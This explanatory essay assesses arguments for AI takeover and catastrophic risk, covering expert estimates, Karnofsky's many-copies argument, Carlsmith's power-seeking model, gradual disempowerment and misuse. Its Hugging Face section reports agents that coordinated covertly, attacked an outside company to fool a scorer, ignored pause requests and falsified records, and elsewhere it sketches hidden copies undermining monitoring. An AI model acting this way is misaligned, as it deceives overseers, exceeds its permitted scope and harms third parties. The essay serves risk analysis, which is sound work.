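The comparison with chess leaves out the resources each side starts with. Chess players start with the same pieces. A program with only a king couldn't beat anyone, however well it played, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate. People currently own the factories, armies and power stations, so it matters how much an AI system could do with what it has at the start.

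Paul Christiano expects powerful AI to be able to attack computer networks, manipulate people, create new weapons and take over robots, according to BetaKit's report on his second Toronto lecture, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). All of these could turn cognitive ability into physical or political power. He thinks that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that surpass the best people at everything. In October he gave a shorter timeline for the danger itself. He saw a real chance that within 6 to 18 months it would be "very hard for humanity to prevail" against AI systems that fought for control, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

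Narayanan is much more doubtful that ability turns into power so quickly. He told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks separate a rise in AI's capabilities from its effects on the world, good or bad. He expects those effects to take decades. Slow adoption would limit how many robots, weapons and institutions an AI system could control at first, but he and Kapoor accept that it doesn't hold back attackers.

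Hinton worries that defence is harder than attack, because "the attacker only needs to be successful once". If an AI system has a 5% chance of success each time it attempts a takeover, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts works is 64%. But if people shut the system down after its first failure, the chance stays at 5%. An AI system would therefore have to hide its failures, survive them or succeed at its first attempt. Each of these becomes easier with greater ability, which is another reason this premise depends so much on superintelligence.

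Bales and colleagues mention two other ways for AI to gain power. A large population of cooperating AI systems might prevail through numbers, and people might hand over power voluntarily, for example by giving AI control of military drones. Human-level systems might be enough for either.

Some economists' reasoning suggests a superintelligence would have no reason to fight people. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage says that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone less able. If a superintelligence is a thousand times better than people at science but only ten times better at gardening, both sides can gain if people do the gardening. MIRI replies that the law only compares trade with no trade. It doesn't show that trade is better than taking what the other side owns, and people didn't keep trading with horses after they invented the car.

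The horse example also shows that takeover need not mean extinction. There are far fewer working horses than a century ago, but horses still exist, partly because people like them. A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly might let them live, though people would no longer be in charge. MIRI expects most unintended goals to include no such concern. It argues that an indifferent superintelligence would use the resources people need, or heat the planet with its industry until people couldn't survive. Christiano thinks many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover, but he doesn't rule out that humanity would survive.

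### Is there only one chance?

Engineers usually make new technology safe by learning from failures. Early aircraft crashed, investigators found out why, and later aircraft became safer. MIRI argues that this can't work for superintelligence, because a serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Methods tested on weaker systems would have to work on the "first critical try", the first time a system has a real opportunity to take over.

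A system's good behaviour without such an opportunity is weak evidence of how it would behave with one. MIRI compares this with choosing a leader. You can't learn how a candidate would use real power by watching how they use it in a board game when they know you are watching. In the earlier calculation, a system with a 90% chance of achieving its goal through cooperation behaves well whether its chance of escape is 5%, 50% or 89%. It turns against its developers only when that chance passes 90%, so its behaviour changes suddenly even if its ability has risen smoothly.

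Critics of this claim reply that capability will rise gradually and that people can correct problems along the way. In a 2022 response to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he argued that people can learn something from experiments and failures before it.

Real systems are unlikely to judge their chances perfectly, so some may try to escape too early. If each of ten unsafe systems has a 20% chance of making this mistake, there is an 89% chance that at least one will, which would warn people about the rest. This assumes that the systems make their mistakes independently, but ten copies of one model might all wait for the same moment.

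The Hugging Face attack could be a warning of this kind, since people recovered from it and studied what the agents had done. But a warning helps only if people find the cause and fix it. MIRI points out that early attempts at deception tend to be clumsy, which leads some observers to dismiss deception altogether. Training can also hide the signs of bad behaviour without removing it, as Christiano's point about penalties for cheating suggests.

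Gradual improvement gives people time to correct mistakes only if it is also slow enough for them to act. Christiano thinks that AI might make ten years of progress in one. If so, by the time a company had spent six months understanding an incident, its newest systems would be the equivalent of five years more advanced.

The one-chance claim depends heavily on the fifth premise. If a system can't defeat people, they will have another chance after it fails, however bad its goals are. People will have many opportunities to intervene if AI can gain a decisive advantage only after a long period of building factories and winning political influence, but they may have none if a single undetected attack would be enough.

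### Positions in late 2026

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. In the first lecture he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and meaningful risk even within 6 to 12 months. He describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and in which anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

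He also said that nobody has a quantitative model of this risk, so any number is a subjective opinion. His estimates seem to have risen. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. On the same podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down.

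| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | Something like a coin flip | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI wipes out humanity |
| MIRI's research leaders | Over 90% | Human extinction, without an aggressive policy response |
| The median AI researcher, according to MIRI's Aaron Scher | About 10% | AI kills everyone, if people keep building it |

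These estimates aren't directly comparable. Christiano's covers takeovers that people survive, while the others are about extinction, and some apply only if governments or companies take no special precautions. The same person may also give different estimates. MIRI quotes Hinton as giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another.

Hinton introduced Christiano in Toronto and said the lectures had alarmed him. He had been telling people that AI might surpass them within ten years, whereas Christiano spoke of 18 months. Freedom Bunker reports that Hinton planned to repeat this to European Union leaders in Dublin on 13 November. He accepts that people would lose a contest of intelligence with a superintelligence, and in August he said he didn't expect people to keep control by "just outthinking them". He has suggested building something like a mother's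 instincts into AI so it cares about people. He therefore hopes to make AI's goals safe (the third premise) rather than to win the conflict.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, opened a 22 November post with "Superintelligence is arriving". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he finds it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained self-improvement or a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He opposes a "handover" of society to AI and calls it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable.

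The figure of 1,000 has no clear meaning. Bales and colleagues explain in their discussion of the intelligence explosion that we may be able to rank levels of intelligence without being able to say how many times larger one is than another. Wang's post is more useful on the remaining obstacles. He thinks AI no longer lacks intelligence, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Narayanan would probably agree that these are the obstacles, but he expects them to take decades to overcome, while Wang thinks the next year will have great consequences.

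Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, criticised Wang for not saying that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Wang did add in a separate post that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all companies to use most of their computing power for customers instead of recursive self-improvement.

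MIRI remained the most pessimistic. Scher told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, that superintelligence built with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". This is a claim about the third premise. MIRI believes that safe superintelligence is possible in principle, but that learning to build it could take several generations of researchers.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the most prominent opponents. Fortune interviewed him in October for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed the year's rogue agents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI. Leaks explain how the agents got out, and better sandboxes would have prevented some of the damage, but this doesn't explain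 why the agents then attacked another company, which is what worries Christiano.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, is similarly dismissive. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that extinction from AI is "a made-up risk" that owes its popularity to science fiction. He doesn't rule it out, but considers it about as likely as an alien landing. Science fiction may well explain why the idea spread, but that doesn't show that any of the five premises is false.

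LeCun mainly fears that a few companies or governments will gain control of AI, which he calls "the biggest danger because it will mediate all of our information diet". The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein also sees the danger in the people who control the technology, and denies that superintelligence is coming. A small group could use an AI system in this way even if the system could not outwit humanity and had no goals of its own.

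## Which catastrophic risks can arise without superintelligence?

Several catastrophic risks could come from AI that is no better than skilled people at most things. A very large number of copies of a human-level system might work together to overpower humanity, and systems with only a few superhuman skills might seek power to pursue their own objectives. People could also gradually lose influence as institutions stop needing them. A few people could use AI to make weapons or seize control of a country.

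### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat all of humanity if they coordinated against it. By "defeat" he meant that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He left aside why AI systems would attempt this and asked only whether they could succeed. His argument, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it:

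1. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 FLOP, and that running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second.
2. The computation used for training would therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.
3. It would equally run about 300 million copies for one year.

That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Working around the clock at human speed, 300 million copies would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time workers.

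The result depends on the ratio of the computing power needed to train the system to the computing power needed to run it. Karnofsky took this ratio from a speculative report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If a human-level system needed 10^27 FLOP to train and as much computing power to run as he assumed, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies. That number could then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers or find ways to run on less computing power.

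Cold Takes suggests that if people tried to switch off the servers, AI systems might recruit or blackmail human allies to rent property and servers for them. The systems might also appear to work for a company while using its machines for something else. Karnofsky doesn't think it would help much if many companies and governments had their own AI, because he expects the total resources of AI systems and people to matter more than who nominally owns the systems.

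His reply assumes that the systems would side with each other against their owners, and this is the most doubtful part of the argument. Copies of one model would share any faulty goal it learned in training, so they might cooperate more easily than people do. Models from rival companies might have no goal in common. If half of all AI systems stayed loyal, people would have as many AI allies as enemies. The copies would also depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, so they would need robots or willing workers before they could do without everyone else.

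A group of human-level AI copies might still count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Even if the group didn't meet Genewein and colleagues' stricter definition, it could be large enough to win a war. A safety test that examined one copy at a time would miss this danger.

### Power-seeking with a few superhuman skills

A system might threaten people without even matching them at most tasks. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties:

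- Advanced capability means that they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to predict how gaining power over people would affect their plans.

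AlphaGo doesn't qualify because, although it makes plans, its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to pursue objectives of its own. A system could write poetry badly and still have all three properties. Carlsmith deliberately made the criteria easy to meet, so some systems that meet them would pose little threat.

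*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses closely related premises and lists situational awareness as a precondition, meaning that a system can recognize that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Advanced models increasingly have some of this ability, since they can often detect when someone is testing them.

Carlsmith divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

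| Step | Probability | Combined probability so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building systems with the three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
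| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the difficulty of building safe versions reflects his uncertainty about how well developers can train out or detect dangerous tendencies. He also thought that people might recover even after $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Serious incidents could lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws or ban certain systems. Nuclear accidents had a similar effect on the use of nuclear power.

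In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Modest changes can produce such a rise, since multiplying each of the first five probabilities by 1.15, which turns 65% into 75% and 40% into 46%, doubles the estimate. When he tried low and high values for every step, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Someone who is now certain that such systems can be built by 2070 but accepts all his other original figures would get about 8%.

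Critics object to multiplying long chains of probabilities, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while twelve give 28%. People may also estimate the later steps without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, earlier warnings have probably failed to produce an adequate response, so Carlsmith's 40% for the next step may be too low. Raising it to 60% would bring his total to 7.7%.

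A catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps did not. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of the steps' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

To check whether splitting the argument into steps had affected his estimate, Carlsmith tried three steps instead of six and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). This is weak reassurance, because he had deliberately kept his estimates consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. A better check would give the two versions to separate groups of forecasters. Asking for one overall number, however, can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also had reasons to think his estimate might be too high. Specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and most people he discussed the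 subject with were already worried about it.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted together and far outside their instructions on a scale that nobody had publicly documented before. Three researchers, including one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

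OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test, in which some tasks turned out to be impossible. It meant the agents to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

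The incident makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination more plausible. The agents divided up the work without being told to cooperate, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

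The agents' coordination was far from perfect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause, and a few refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single internal model, so the incident is little evidence of whether systems from rival companies would cooperate.

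It also resembles Carlsmith's argument on a small scale, since the agents gained access and control as a means to an end. OpenAI found that training had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating, and that the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. But the damage was far less than $1 trillion, and neither report describes an attempt to rule people.

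The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small and fairly obvious tests. In every case it saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, whereas in Christiano's account they discussed hiding their cheating from human administrators. The difference matters for judging their motives, but falsified records that fool a scorer can also mislead a person who reads them.

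The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. They also had to rely on one of the models involved to read most of the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in the time available. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI had run the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for its products. It later found that the normal ChatGPT setup could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in this test. It also calculated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company produced these figures itself, after it knew what had happened, but they still suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal.

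Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several early signs. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the staff who led the response to a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. Carlsmith's hope that people will correct problems as they appear depends on information reaching someone who can act on it. OpenAI responded to the attack by isolating the internal model, delaying major training runs and extending its monitoring.

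OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The attack was a temporary failure of oversight. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI stopped the remaining test runs once it discovered what the agents were doing.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal capacity. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expected that within another six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw in each new model, until it controlled the company and governments depended on its systems.

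A reader replied that most ways of seizing physical power would not be available within six months, but Cotra's six months seem to refer only to the hidden copies, with a takeover coming later. Her "50%" is a personal impression on an undefined scale, and the remaining steps could be much harder than the ones the agents have already taken. But her scenario doesn't need a superintelligence at the start, because the company would keep building more capable models and the hidden group would only have to recruit them.

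### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose control of their societies without any AI system seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions, even if AI never makes a sudden jump in ability.

They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force and workers would have less money to spend. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

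In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell to 6%, workers as a group would earn as much as before, but their smaller share would give them only a tenth of their former influence as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI companies drove up the price of land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs, even in a very rich economy.

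Competition would make this loss of human influence hard to stop. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes them easier to replace. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Aligning each AI system with its owner doesn't solve the problem, because people as a whole could lose influence even if every owner got what they asked for.

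*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. It lists the AI competency needed for such a gradual loss of control as "variable". Kulveit and colleagues' version needs AI that can compete with people in almost every kind of work, which demands great breadth but not ability above the human level.

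One objection is that earlier technology made most people richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that looms and calculators automated narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, while AI might do the rest as well. The process would stall if Narayanan is right that people will keep doing the essential work between the tasks AI can do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while firms still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some bargaining power.

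People may also keep power after the economy no longer depends on their work. Retired people have property and votes, and politicians try hard not to upset them. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' labour, and many are autocratic, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. These examples suggest that people can keep established rights even when their work is not needed. The comparisons are imperfect because people still staff the courts, armies and ministries that protect those rights.

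The theory predicts that labour's share of income will fall as AI spreads, and that governments will become less responsive to voters as they come to rely on taxes from AI companies. Economists could check both predictions. If labour's share held steady for years while AI did more and more of the work, that would be evidence against the theory.

### Weapons and the concentration of power

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out disasters in which AI causes harm by doing what its users want. For example, some people want to cause mass casualties but don't know how, and AI could give them the weapons expertise they lack.

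Suppose 10,000 people have the skills for a certain kind of attack, and one person in ten million would carry it out if able. The expected number of attackers is 0.001. If an AI system gave another 50 million people the same skills, the expected number would rise to about five. The system would need to be as useful as an expert adviser in one dangerous field, but it would not need general intelligence or goals of its own.

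Biological and chemical weapons require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, so many of those five attackers would probably fail. Cyberattacks have fewer physical requirements, and agents can carry them out as well as advise on them. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and warns that people may use such models for deliberate attacks. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. A new disease would probably be harder to defend against, because protecting a whole population takes far longer than fixing a program. Even a terrible attack might leave most of humanity alive, so it need not be existential in Carlsmith's sense.

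AI could also help a small group seize or keep power by replacing the people whose cooperation rulers now need. Suppose that a plot to overthrow a government needs 1,000 soldiers and officials, fails if even one of them refuses or reveals it, and each independently has a 99% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them go along is about 0.004%. If AI replaced all but ten of them, the chance would be about 90%. Real plots can survive some refusals, but the calculation shows how much protection comes from needing many people.

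Kulveit and colleagues also argue that even the most abusive states in history depended on people, which limited what those states could do and eventually brought down the ones that failed to meet basic needs. A ruler with reliable AI police, administrators and weapons would face a much weaker limit. The AI systems would have to match people in those jobs and control enough machines to enforce orders, but they would not have to be smarter than people.

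Better alignment could make this danger worse, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey a dictator. Wide access to AI would make it harder for one group to dominate the others but would also give more people the means to build weapons. Policies therefore have to balance these risks, for example by giving many groups access to general systems while restricting the few skills most useful for mass attacks.

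### The least capability each argument needs

The levels in the table are minimums, not safe limits. A system that meets one might still do no harm, and greater ability would make most of these dangers worse.

| Argument | Least capability required | Does the AI have to seek power? | What else has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single superintelligence takes over | Far above people in virtually every domain that matters for power | Yes | Its developers fail to make its goals safe |
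| Many copies overpower people | Roughly human level, with enough copies to rival a large population | Yes | The copies coordinate, and people can't shut them down |
| Power-seeking systems disempower people (Carlsmith) | Better than the best people at some tasks that bring power, with planning and strategic awareness | Yes | People use unsafe systems and fail to contain the damage |
| People gradually lose influence | Competitive with people in almost all kinds of work | No | Laws, votes and ownership fail to protect people's influence |
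| Someone uses AI to make or use weapons | Expert-level help in one dangerous field | No | The attacker has the intent and the means, and defences fail |
| A small group seizes power | Able to replace most of the soldiers, police and officials the group would need | No | The group controls the systems, and nobody can stop it |
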